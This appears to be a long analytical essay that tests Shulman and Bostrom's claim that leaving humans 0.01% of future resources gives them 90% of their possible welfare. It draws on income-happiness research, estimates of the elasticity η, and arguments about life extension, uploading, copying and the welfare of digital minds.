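The two sides then reanalysed his data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) and found both patterns. Among the least happy 15–20% of people, happiness rises quickly with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that. They suggested that the remaining misery may come from causes such as bereavement and clinical depression, which a high income does not relieve. In the middle of the distribution happiness rises steadily, and among the happiest 30% it rises faster above $100,000 than below. They concluded that Kahneman and Deaton's questions had really measured unhappiness.

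Critics have questioned this settlement. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the reanalysis took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study rather than estimating it from the new data. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object to treating the result as the effect of money on unhappy people. That interpretation assumes that nothing else explains the link between income and happiness, and that people near the bottom of the happiness distribution would stay near the bottom if they earned more. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* describes studies of Americans' time use, and a German survey, in which income had no relationship with daily happiness.

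Where researchers do find a link between income and happiness, it is weak. Killingsworth and colleagues report that median happiness differs by about 5 points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In the 2010 data, a roughly fourfold difference in income affected daily feelings less than a third as much as a headache did.

### Rising happiness and shrinking gains

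Happiness can keep rising with income even as each extra dollar adds less. In Killingsworth's data, the expected difference in happiness between households earning $20,000 and $60,000 is the same as between households earning $60,000 and $180,000. The second income gap is three times as wide, so each dollar within it corresponds to a third as much happiness on average. The next equal difference would be between $180,000 and $540,000.

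Kahneman and Deaton connect this to Weber's law, which holds that people respond to percentage changes in a stimulus, such as the loudness of a sound, rather than absolute ones. In economists' terms, a straight line against the logarithm of income corresponds to η = 1. With a higher η, the line would flatten as income rose but never reach a plateau. At η = 1.5, its slope would halve each time income quadrupled. Killingsworth's slopes are almost identical below and above $80,000, so his data fit η = 1 better, provided that each point on his scale represents the same amount of happiness.

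Within one country, a rich person may be happy partly because she is richer than her neighbours, and that part of the gain would disappear if everyone became rich at once. Comparisons between countries avoid some of this problem. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that raising a country's average income does not raise its average well-being, and others later limited the claim to countries that have met their people's basic needs. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tested that version on 155 countries with over 95% of the world's population and found no point at which the link between income and well-being disappears. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found that people's everyday feelings also improve as their own country gets richer, though it makes no claim about causes.

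Stevenson and Wolfers found that the same percentage rise in income went with a gain in ladder scores about two and a half times as large in countries above $15,000 per person as in countries below. Within countries, the line relating scores to the logarithm of income was steeper above a household income of $15,000 in 61 countries and shallower in 37. Taken literally, a line that gets steeper means that η is below 1. That would count against C, because gains would then shrink too slowly for a tiny share of resources to capture most of them.

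There is little evidence about people with the highest incomes, however. In a 2007 American poll that Stevenson and Wolfers use, only eight respondents had household incomes above $500,000, and all of them called themselves very happy. Killingsworth had to group everyone above $500,000 together because they made up just 1.2% of his sample.

### People who are already rich

Wealthy people are the best available guide to life under C, where the average human would have 100 times today's average once the economy was a million times larger. Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared 33,269 Americans of ordinary and high incomes with two wealthy groups from earlier studies, one of 2,129 millionaires and one of 49 people from the 1983 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, each worth more than $125 million. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money happiness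 researcher finds* (2024), the wealthy groups averaged between 5.5 and 6 out of 7 for life satisfaction, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000 and just above 4 for people earning around $15,000.

Killingsworth reports that the gap in happiness between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times as large as the gap between middle- and low-income people. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* cautions that the study does not prove that money causes happiness. It also notes that the wealthy groups never reported their feelings in real time.

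The millionaires' incomes give a further reason for doubt. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and going from $15,000 to $75,000 raises it by one step, three more steps would require about $9 million a year. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues surveyed the millionaires in 17 countries for *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (2018). Their median income was between $100,000 and $150,000, and over a third earned less than $50,000. So either wealth raises satisfaction far more than income does, perhaps by making people feel secure, or the groups differ in some other way.

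The wording of the questions may be part of the explanation. Killingsworth's American respondents rated their satisfaction from "Not at all" to "Extremely", while the millionaires said how strongly they agreed that they were satisfied with their lives. People probably find it easier to agree strongly that they are satisfied than to call themselves extremely satisfied.

Comparing the millionaires with one another avoids this problem, and among them the curve looks nearly flat. Average satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7 across groups worth from $1.5 million to more than $15 million. In a second sample of 2,026 millionaires, Donnelly and colleagues again found only modest gains, and only among those with more than $10 million. These results are consistent with η above 1, but they could also arise because people who already score nearly 6 have little room to score higher.

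### What governments assume

Governments need a value for η because they often compare what a pound is worth to different people. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's appraisal manual, uses two values. For comparisons between rich and poor people it uses 1.3, which makes a pound worth about two and a half times as much to someone on half the typical income. For comparisons between the present and the future it uses 1. Future people will probably be richer, so the Treasury discounts their gains by η times the expected growth rate of 2% a year, and adds 1.5% for impatience and the risk of catastrophe. A 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, recommended 1.4, but the Trump administration withdrew that revision in 2025.

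The British figure of 1.3 comes from happiness surveys. In a 2008 paper, the economists Layard, Mayraz and Nickell used six surveys covering more than 50 countries to estimate the η that best matched how reported well-being changed with income. Their estimates ran from 1.19 to 1.34 and averaged about 1.26. These values are higher than the η implied by Killingsworth's straight line, even though both methods use self-reported happiness.

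Economists also infer η from income taxes. They assume that a government sets tax rates so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare. In that case

η = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a)

where m is the tax rate on a person's last pound and a is the share of her whole income that she pays. Someone who pays 30% on her last pound and 20% overall implies an η of about 1.6. The weakness of this method is that tax rates also reflect lobbying, elections and worries about discouraging work.

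Economists can also estimate η from how much people save when interest rates change, or from the risks they accept. At η = 1, a person would be indifferent between keeping her income and tossing a coin that either doubles or halves it. At η = 2, she would refuse that bet, and would risk at most a third of her income for the same chance of doubling it. But someone may dislike gambling for reasons unrelated to how much she would enjoy the money.

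This evidence could reasonably support any value from just under 1 to about 2. The choice makes a moderate difference for most government projects but an enormous one for the 90% figure.

### Testing the 90% figure

Suppose humans hold a share s of an economy G times the size of today's, and their population stays the same. The average human then consumes sG times today's average under C, and G times today's average under A. If u(c) is the welfare of someone who consumes c times today's average, the fraction of the possible gain that C gives humans is

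[u(sG) − u(1)] / [u(G) − u(1)]

The table applies economists' usual formula for welfare to the 0.01% share from Shulman and Bostrom, a calculation they do not make. Its figures illustrate what the formula implies and are not measurements.

| Growth factor (G) | Average human under C, compared with today | η = 0.9 | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | the same | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
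| 100,000 | 10 times | 12% | 20% | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| 1 million | 100 times | 20% | 33% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 million | 10,000 times | 28% | 50% | 94% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 trillion (10^12) | 100 million times | 36% | 67% | 99.6% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10^40 | 10^36 times | 40% | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In the η = 1 column, each tenfold increase in consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Because 0.01% is four tenfold steps below 100%, humans are always four steps worse off under C than under A. If the economy grows a millionfold, they rise six steps under A and two under C, which is a third of the gain. If it grows by a factor of G, the fraction is 1 − 4/log₁₀(G). For the fraction to reach 90%, the four missing steps must be a tenth of the total, so the economy must grow by forty steps, or a factor of 10⁴⁰.

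An economy 10^40 times larger than today's seems implausible. If each unit of energy produced as much as it does now, using the Sun's whole output would give a G of about 2 × 10^13, and C would provide 70% of the gain. Using every star in 20 billion galaxies, assuming each is as bright as the Sun, would raise that to 88%. So at η = 1, Shulman and Bostrom's figure can't be reached unless energy becomes vastly more productive.

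Humans reach 90% of the gain much more easily if η is slightly above 1. At η = 1.1 they get there once the economy is about a trillion times larger, and at η = 1.3 once it is about 18 million times larger. An η of 1.1 would probably make Shulman and Bostrom right about an economy that uses the whole Sun, but no survey or tax schedule can reliably distinguish 1.1 from 1.

When η is below 1, C does badly however large the economy becomes. The fraction of the possible gain that humans get under C cannot exceed s^(1−η). For a share of 0.01%, that limit is about 40% at η = 0.9 and about 16% at η = 0.8. If the steeper line that Stevenson and Wolfers found among rich countries reflected how welfare grows, accepting C would deprive humans of most of their possible gain.

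By the same arithmetic, at η = 1 humans would need about 25% of resources to get 90% of the possible gain in an economy a million times larger than today's, and about 6% in one a trillion times larger. These figures give some support to the people who would leave humans around 10%. At η = 2 humans would need far less. They would get 90% of the gain once each person had ten times today's average, so in an economy a trillion times larger a hundred-billionth of all resources would be enough, and 0.01% would be extremely generous.

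For any η above 1, then, the amount each human has matters more than the percentage humans hold. Once the economy is very large, humans reach 90% of the gain at about 10 times today's average if η is 2, 100 times if η is 1.5, and roughly 2,000 times if η is 1.3. If the economy turned out smaller than expected, a rule that guaranteed one of these amounts would protect humans better than one that guaranteed a percentage. A larger human population would need more in total, so if the population grew tenfold, every figure in the table would fall to the figure for an economy a tenth as large.

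### Starting from a life barely worth living

The table treats today's average standard of living as zero. The scores rise if zero is instead a life that is barely worth living.

If such a life requires a tenth of today's average consumption, the scores in the table change exactly as if the economy were ten times larger. At η = 1 and a millionfold economy, C's score rises from 33% to 43%, and reaching 90% still takes an economy 10^39 times larger than today's. At η = 2, C already scores 90% when the economy is only 10,000 times larger, although the average human under C then has exactly what she has now. Someone who hears that C gives humans 90% of what they could have would probably expect them to be better off than today.

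The formula also assumes that welfare depends only on consumption, when much of what makes life good doesn't cost anything. The surveys can give a rough idea of how much this matters. If 5 points separate $15,000 from $250,000, each tenfold increase in income adds about 4 points on the 100-point scale. In a millionfold economy C would then add about 8 points to the average person's happiness, and A would add about 25. Imagine that a typical person today scores 65:

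- Counting from today, C provides 8 of 25 points, or about a third of the gain.
- If life becomes worth living at the middle of the scale, C gives her 23 points and A gives her 40, so C scores 59%.
- If every score above zero counts as worth living, she has 73 points under C and 90 under A, and C scores 82%.

The bottom of the scale is labelled "Very bad", so the third way of counting seems too favourable to C. The comparison still shows how much the score can change while the economy and everyone's happiness stay the same.

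### Beyond the data

Most of these surveys compare people whose incomes differ by a factor of 20 or 30, but the table covers differences of a million or more. If the average person today consumes £20,000 a year, a millionfold economy would give her £2 million a year under C and £20 billion under A. Some people already live on £2 million a year, so the surveys of rich people have at least some bearing on C, but nobody spends £20 billion a year on herself. The 90% figure therefore depends on one income near the edge of the evidence and another far beyond it.

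Reported happiness also cannot keep rising with the logarithm of income forever, because survey scales have a maximum. At 4 points for every tenfold increase, a trillionfold rise in consumption would add almost 50 points, and the typical person in Killingsworth's sample already scored above the middle of a 100-point scale. If scores leveled off, this could mean that people had reached the limit of human happiness, or only that they were already giving the highest answer. People might also change what they mean by "Very good" as they get used to living better, so a person could become much happier while giving the same answer.

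Even well below the top of a scale, nobody knows whether its points are equal steps in welfare. Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that their method treats the difference between "very happy" and "pretty happy" as equal to the difference between "pretty happy" and "not too happy". If moving from 8 to 9 on a ten-point scale takes a much larger improvement in someone's life than moving from 4 to 5, welfare grows faster than the scores do, and the real η is lower than the estimates. If it takes a smaller improvement, the real η is higher. Whether η is 1 or 1.3 could depend on this alone.

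Wealth may also give people less control over their lives in a world with digital minds than it does today. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness. Today a high income usually brings control, because a rich person can leave a bad job, move house or hire a lawyer. Under C, humans could be extremely rich while digital minds that vastly outnumbered them made most of the important decisions. If wealth makes people happier because it gives them control, humans would gain less than the table shows, and they would do better to ask for secure rights and a say in decisions than for more resources.

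The surveys also cover only what money can buy today. People who became a hundred times richer in 1700 could have bought more servants and larger houses, but not antibiotics. Goods not yet invented could make very high consumption worth much more than these curves suggest, and it is unclear whether people with only 0.01% of resources could afford them.

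## What enhancement, uploading and longer lives would change

Surveys of income and happiness cover people who live about 80 years, in ordinary bodies, and spend their money on what companies sell today. Happiness may appear to level off at high incomes only because of these limits. Shulman and Bostrom note that people can only live so long, feel so much joy and have so many children. They use this to explain why digital minds could benefit more from resources, but they add in a footnote that enhanced or uploaded humans might share some of the advantages. If so, leaving humans 0.01% of resources might be much less generous than it seems.

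Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) mentions resource-intensive new ways to reach very high well-being. This remark counts against the 90% figure, though the remark and the figure could each be right about different people. The 90% figure therefore depends on which new options keep absorbing resources and how many people would want them.

Economists' usual formula for the welfare people get from consumption allows for such options. Its elasticity sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and the risk of human extinction, considers elasticities from 0.7 to 2 and favors values above 1, at which welfare stays below a fixed limit however much a person consumes. That limit applies to what she can enjoy at any one time, and a longer life gives her more time to enjoy it.

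### A longer life in a human body

Ending ageing would probably take fewer resources than the other big changes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007), while the average person now has about 40 years left. He calls this assumption conservative, because very advanced AI could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

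Once the treatments exist, giving them to one more person should cost fairly little, so humans could probably afford them under C as easily as under A. Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, argue that the benefits would be enormous on many ethical views, because the same number of people would live more and better years. But keeping the population the same would require far fewer births. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, a world of 1,400-year lives would eventually hold about 180 billion people, more than 20 times as many as now, and each person's part of the human share would shrink accordingly.

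After curing ageing, people could spend more on avoiding accidents. The economists Hall and Jones point out that extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, while an extra year of life keeps its value. They calculate that health should probably take more than 30% of American spending by the middle of this century, even though life-extending technology has sharply diminishing returns.

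Suppose every tenfold increase in spending on safety halves the yearly risk of death. A person could spend 10,000 times as much under A as under C, so her life expectancy would be 16 times as long, or about 22,400 years instead of 1,400. Under C she would get only 6% of the years she would get under A. But someone who discounts the future by 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses, would value the two lives almost equally. To her, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 32.6 undiscounted years, and one of 22,400 years is worth about 33.3.

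### Better moods, sharper minds and virtual worlds

The philosopher David Pearce has argued that engineers could redesign biological minds to run on "gradients of bliss" instead of the full range from pleasure to pain. Shulman and Bostrom agree that technology could greatly improve the balance of pleasure and pain in humans. They expect this to cost more for humans than for minds designed from scratch, because it might require brain surgery or long, careful adjustment of drugs. But a brain can use only so much treatment, so the benefit should level off once everyone has the best available.

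A cheap treatment would make C look better. In the earlier estimate from happiness surveys, an economy a million times larger added about 8 points to a typical person's happiness under C and 25 under A. If a treatment that everyone could afford added 10 points under both policies, C would provide 18 of a possible 35 points, or about half instead of a third.

Changing how people feel could also make them harder to satisfy. Human gains from extra resources flatten partly because of boredom and tolerance. Someone who never tired of yachts might always want another, though someone who never tired of sunsets would need nothing extra. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* warns that a digital mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, and that on some objective list theories a good life needs a balance of different goods. The same would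 presumably be true of an enhanced human.

Drugs, implants or genetic changes might improve memory and reasoning too. These gains should also level off as long as the mind stays in a human head, which has limited room and can shed only so much heat.

Virtual worlds should also need few resources, because a simulation needs only enough detail for the senses of the person inside it. It needs more if its other inhabitants are conscious. A city of a million minds at 20 watts each would need 20 megawatts, and their welfare would matter too. Bostrom and Shulman say that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment, though well-off digital actors could play characters who suffer. Some people would also prefer the real thing to any simulation. A person who wants to own a real Scottish island, or to be the first to walk on a distant planet, still has to compete for something scarce.

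### Living as software

Moving into software would save resources at first. An upload as efficient as a brain would need about 20 watts, plus whatever her surroundings required, while the average person today uses 2,500. Bostrom notes that uploads who made regular backups could live far longer than 1,400 years, since in an accident they would lose only their most recent memories.

An upload could then spend her savings on running faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains from speed to be close to linear at first, with twice the speed requiring about twice the hardware. They present this as one way digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. An uploaded human could become one in the same way, so their case for giving digital minds nearly everything also weakens the claim that humans would need only a small share.

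An upload might value every year of subjective life equally. Under C, her part of the human share provides enough hardware to run her 100 times as fast as a brain, so she lives through 8,000 years in 80 calendar years. Under A, she has 10,000 times as much hardware, so she runs a million times as fast and lives through 80 million years. C therefore gives her 0.01% of the subjective years she would have under A, the same percentage as the human share of resources under C. A human share of 10% would give her 10%, and the share would have to be 90% for her to reach Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

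Few people value every additional year equally. Bostrom's model includes a milder form of diminishing returns for years of healthy life, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics that works as η does for consumption. A person with this curvature would accept a coin toss between immediate death and a longer life only if winning multiplied her remaining years by more than about 2.6. She would still do very badly under C, because 8,000 years would be worth only about 0.11% as much to her as 80 million. But the 0.26 is an estimate for lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows how people would value their millionth year.

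Discounting can reverse the result. If an upload discounts her future by 3% for each year she experiences, the next 80 years of experience contain about 91% of the value of an endless life, and 8,000 years contain practically all of it. C then scores nearly 100%. But if she discounts by calendar year instead and runs fast, she can fit a million years of experience into the first year, before discounting has much effect, and C's score falls back to 0.01%.

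C can also fully satisfy someone who wants a finite life, such as a person who would like to live for 5,000 years and then stop. The philosopher Douglas MacLean (2024) doubts that many people feel this way. He describes the desire to live as one of the few desires that do not diminish as we get more of what we want, and says we would suspect depression in a healthy person who was tired of life. Bernard Williams took the opposite view in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay about a woman in a play who has lived for 342 years and is bored with everything. He argued that an endless life would become unbearably dull for anyone who kept the same character, though both he and MacLean were judging from lives of under a century.

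### Copies and larger minds

Any one upload could be sped up only so far. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to run thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than humans, with costs rising steeply near the limit. An upload with money left could copy herself, and each copy would cost about as much to run as she did.

Whether a person benefits from being copied depends on what a copy is. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, but the extra experience might belong to somebody else. Their earlier paper leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. In the comments on the forum post *What life will be like for humans if aligned ASI is created*, one reader thought that nobody is obliged to spend her computing power on copies who will change until they are almost unrelated to her.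 Another replied that the copies would differ from her much as her future self will.

If an uploaded person's copies are like future selves, having a thousand of them is as good for her as living a thousand times as long, and 0.01% of the resources gives her 0.01% of the possible benefit. If they are more like children, she gains a little security from having a few, and creating more is mainly for their sake.

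An upload could also grow. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists several ways for software minds to improve themselves, including better algorithms, changes to their own motivations and new mental modules. Someone who wanted to understand all of mathematics, or to have ten thousand close friends, might need a much larger mind. Nobody knows how quickly the benefits of more hardware would level off. If a person's welfare rose with the square root of her hardware, C would give her 1% of the welfare that A would.

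The size of a mind has limits too, because nothing travels faster than light. A thought would take several hours to cross a mind as wide as Neptune's orbit, and years to cross one spread over neighbouring stars.

### What 0.01% could pay for

Defenders of C can reply that a small share of a vast total would cover most of this. The table is based on the assumptions that ten billion people divide 0.01% of the Sun's output, about 3.8 terawatts each, and that running a human mind at normal speed takes 20 watts.

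| What one person wants | Power needed | Part of her share under C |
|---|---|---|
| Today's average energy use | 2,500 watts | less than a billionth |
| Life as an upload, 1,000 times normal speed | 20 kilowatts | about 5 billionths |
| Life as an upload, a million times normal speed | 20 megawatts | about 0.0005% |
| 100,000 copies, each at a million times normal speed | 2 terawatts | about half |
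| A million copies, each at a million times normal speed | 20 terawatts | about 5 times her share |
| A mind that uses the Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 watts | 100 trillion times her share |

Once the economy uses the whole Sun, even the fastest upload can run at top speed on a tiny fraction of her share, so A could not make her any faster. The upload who ran only 100 times as fast under C lived in a poorer economy, where her share of 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth would support roughly that speed. C is enough for cures, longer lives, better moods, virtual worlds and high speed.

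C cannot satisfy every want that people might have, because some wants have no limit. An upload who thinks of her copies as herself can always use more hardware. An upload who wants the longest possible life can always use more energy, if she can store it and go on living after the stars have burned out, because how long she lives then depends on how much energy she owns. A 0.01% share of resources still gives either of them about 0.01% of what she wants.

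On the largest reading of the share, C gives each person about 20 million stars, easily enough for a mind that used one star's entire output. A much bigger mind would be very slow, so even someone who wanted to grow as large as possible might be nearly satisfied. The remaining wishes are for more copies or more years, which separate computers can provide independently.

### Is she still the same person?

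Anyone who uploads is betting that the software will be conscious and will be the same person. Bostrom and Shulman think it would be, and compare uploading to waking from a coma. A scan that leaves the original unharmed is a harder case. If a woman's doctors proposed to kill her after such a scan because her copy was doing well, she would surely refuse, which suggests that she does not regard the copy's survival as equivalent to her own.

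For someone who discounts her future experience by 3% a year, an endless life as an upload is worth only about 2% more than 1,400 expected years in a healthy body. She should refuse to upload if she thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that it would kill her. Someone who counts all years equally has a much better reason to accept the risk. The people who choose to upload may therefore mostly be those whom C satisfies least.

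A very long life raises a similar doubt even without a scan. After 8,000 years, an upload may remember almost nothing of her first 80 and care about quite different things. If she regards that future self as a stranger, she has less reason to want those later years for her own sake. Her gains then level off, so C does better.

Shulman and Bostrom, citing Agar, warn that radical changes to a person's mind could destroy her identity or other features of human nature that we value. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argued against radical enhancement. He thought the experiences and relationships that people treasure suit creatures with roughly human abilities, so someone with far greater abilities might lose those experiences and relationships. If he is right, people would do better to avoid most of the options that are out of reach under C, and C comes much closer to the best outcome for humans.

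But people's wishes may change. Someone who accepts a modest improvement may then want the next, and after many steps she may need a star to be satisfied. It is unclear whether C should be judged by her original standard or her new one. As a safeguard for minds in software, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting saved earlier versions approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. This would give the original wishes more influence, but it could also prevent changes that the person would later have been glad of.

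The most modest minimum Bostrom and Shulman propose for humans is a fantastically good life for everyone, including the option of "posthuman" paths of development. They do not say how far those paths should go. Letting people live for thousands of years at high speed would take very few resources, but letting everyone grow or multiply without limit could use up any share.

The choice should also be free. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson predicted that uploads would reproduce quickly and that wages would fall, although total wealth should rise. A worker who could no longer afford to feed her body might upload to survive. Bostrom and Shulman also worry about pressure from employers, political movements and families. Humans could refuse more easily if each kept her part of the human share whatever she chose.

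### Who gets the human share?

If people can become software, an agreement like C has to define who counts as human. Reserving the share for biological humans would take it away from anyone who uploaded, even if her memories, feelings and plans stayed the same. This rule would conflict with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle that a difference in material alone does not change moral status.

Counting every mind that descends from a human brain as human would create a different problem, because copies could take almost all of the human share. Suppose 1% of ten billion people upload and make a million copies each. There would then be about 100 trillion claimants. If they split the human share equally, the people who never copied themselves would together get about 0.01% of it, or one part in 100 million of all resources.

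A better rule would give each person a fixed amount on a set date and require her to divide it with any copies she made later. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, where people who copied themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. With a fixed date, no one would have to decide which later minds are human. Children born after that date would need a separate provision, or they would depend entirely on what their parents left them.

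If nearly everyone uploaded, the two sides of the bargain would overlap. Someone who ran fast on cheap hardware would be both a human and a super-beneficiary, and the wording of policy C does not settle which side that person belongs to. Policy A, which gives everything to humans, would also look much better to a total utilitarian. It scored close to zero on that view because biological humans get so little welfare from each unit of resources. If uploads got half as much welfare from the same hardware as the best possible minds, A would score 50%.

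This could weaken the case for compromise. Suppose everyone becomes an upload who wants as many years or copies as possible. C then scores only 0.01% from the human standpoint. If both standards are equally likely to be right, C averages 50%, while A averages 75%. If Shulman and Bostrom's figure is right, C still averages about 95% for people who stay in their bodies or who want a long but finite life.

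Uploads might do much worse than half. Shulman and Bostrom point out that large parts of the human brain, such as the areas that process fine visual detail, seem to add little to awareness, and an upload would have to run them unless she were willing to lose them. Digital minds designed from scratch could also object that ten billion people had taken everything just because they were there first.

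## Whether digital welfare grows in proportion to computing power

Uploads and minds designed from scratch would both base their claims on their ability to turn hardware into welfare. Shulman and Bostrom's case for giving digital minds nearly everything also assumes that doubling the computing power always produces about twice the welfare. Extra computing power could run more minds, faster minds, bigger minds or minds with stronger feelings, but not all of these uses could keep absorbing resources on the scale of a star.

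### More copies

If one computer runs a happy mind, a second computer can run another. Bostrom and Shulman claim that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience. They add in a footnote that the runs have to be independent and that the extra experience feels exactly the same.

If both machines go through exactly the same thoughts, it is less obvious that the second run adds anything. There might be two experiences, or one experience with two physical causes. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication.

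His main argument is ethical. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so the suffering gives nobody a reason not to make the copy. Torturing a person would also add no pain if an exact duplicate of the resulting brain state already existed in a distant galaxy. In an infinite universe, chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere, so nobody could ever cause or prevent pain.

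Bostrom also thinks Unification would undermine science. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and get 3.1 kelvin instead of the correct 2.7. Normally such errors are rare, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that the temperature is 2.7. If identical experiences merged into one, each possible experience of reading a thermometer would occur once, and the errors would be as common as the correct readings.

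The appeal to infinity is a weaker ethical argument than it seems, because even if Duplication is true, an infinite universe already contains an infinite amount of pain. One more victim does not change the total, so a utilitarian needs another way to explain why that victim matters. The torture example is convincing without the appeal to infinity.

Bostrom could find only one defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. A surgeon swaps matching parts of the two brains, one small pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, no single swap seems to move you, yet you finish at the other end of the table. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there can be two experiences at every stage, regardless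 of which person is which.

Even if Zuboff is right, digital welfare would lose little, because copies do not have to be identical. If one wakes to rain and another to sunshine, their thoughts soon diverge. Unification would matter mainly to someone who wanted to fill galaxies with the same perfect moment over and over. (Some moral views also give less and less value to similar lives, which is a separate doubt.)

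A more practical difficulty is that more hardware does not always mean more copies. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running a conscious mind. He slides a thin insulating sheet through every wire and component, splitting each lengthwise, and then pulls the two halves apart. This leaves two computers and two streams of experience. Bostrom argues that the second stream begins when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond to different inputs on its own. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half.

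A computer with wires twice as thick carries twice the current but still runs one mind. Doubling each tiny component and immediately merging the outputs adds no experience either, because a single logic gate is too simple to have experiences. A data centre that did every calculation twice and compared the results after each step to catch errors would use double the power but might still produce only one experience. Bostrom argues that the number of experiences could also be a fraction, such as one and a half, if the insulation between two copies of a circuit were unreliable and let signals through with some probability.

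Digital welfare therefore grows with the number of independent computations. It grows with energy or hardware only if engineers do not waste them on redundancy. Welfare can still grow in proportion to computing power, because a well-designed second data centre can do as much independent computing as the first.

### Faster minds

Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate from Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* that doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware. They add that this should hold up to speeds far above human ones. Processors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so one processor can simulate many neurons in turn. To double the mind's speed, an engineer can use twice as many processors and give each one half as many neurons.

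Adding processors stops making a digital mind faster once they spend most of their time waiting for signals from each other. Engineers can then run each chip faster, but that usually requires a higher voltage. If power rose with the cube of speed, a mind would need 1,000 times as much power to think ten times as fast, enough to run 1,000 minds at the original speed.

Below that limit, speed and numbers are interchangeable. Suppose that n minds run at s times normal speed, that each needs an amount c of compute at normal speed, and that each gets q units of welfare from every year it lives through. Then

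compute used = n × s × c

welfare per calendar year = n × s × q

Welfare per unit of compute is q/c, whether the compute is used to run more minds (n) or to run them faster (s). One mind running at 1,000 times normal speed gets as much welfare in a calendar year as 1,000 minds at normal speed, and needs the same amount of hardware.

The second equation measures time as the mind experiences it. Bostrom and Shulman defend this by saying that running a computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Mogensen disagrees in *Welfare and felt duration* (2023). He accepts that it seems natural to judge how long a pain lasts from the sufferer's perspective, but argues that nobody has explained what felt duration is without making it implausible that it is what counts. His summary of the paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral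 weights*, mostly discusses pain and starts from the obvious point that longer pains are worse.

One theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that a minute feels longer when it contains more frames. On this theory, a mind running at 1,000 times normal speed would have 1,000 times as many frames per minute, each lasting a thousandth as long. It would have 1,000 times as much welfare per minute as a mind at normal speed if welfare depends on the number of happy frames, but no more if welfare depends on how much time those frames fill.

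Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* reaches the opposite conclusion. It discusses animals, some of which may have more moments of experience per second than others, and puts the chance of morally relevant differences in the experience of time at about 70%. The digital case seems easier to judge, because a fly and a human differ in almost everything, while a program run at twice the speed goes through exactly the same thoughts, memories and decisions and could not tell the difference without a clock.

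Counting only clock time would also have the strange consequence that the best way to use compute is to run vast numbers of minds as slowly as possible. Slowing a mind a thousandfold would cut its power use by about the same factor, and an hour of bliss on the clock would count just as much as before, even though the mind would experience less than four seconds. Someone who holds this view could say that experience disappears below a certain speed, but would then need to explain why the best speed is just above it.

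If welfare depends on clock time rather than felt time, it can still grow in proportion to compute, because twice the hardware runs twice as many minds. But existing minds would gain almost nothing from more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom argued that resources could make existing minds run faster, in reply to people who see no value in adding new lives. Their reply works only if felt time counts. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between clock time and felt time as an open question.

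### Stronger feelings

Designers might also build minds that feel more in each moment. If evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, as Shulman and Bostrom argue, an engineer could make pleasures just as strong. They suggest, more speculatively, that bliss and misery could both go beyond anything humans feel.

The evolutionary argument assumes that feelings are as strong as the effort they are meant to produce. But a mild pain might protect an animal as well as an agonising one if the animal cannot ignore it. The argument also supports an increase only up to the intensity of the worst pains, since evolution's bias is not evidence about stronger feelings.

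It matters more for the division of resources that stronger feelings would raise welfare only by a fixed factor. Suppose the worst human pain is ten times as intense as the greatest human pleasure. Removing this imbalance could produce up to ten times as much happiness from the same compute. It would not change the proportion by which welfare grows when compute doubles, since every mind would already have the better design. Shulman and Bostrom mention one exception. A larger mind might contain a greater amount of the most intense experience possible, in which case the extra welfare would come from the mind's size.

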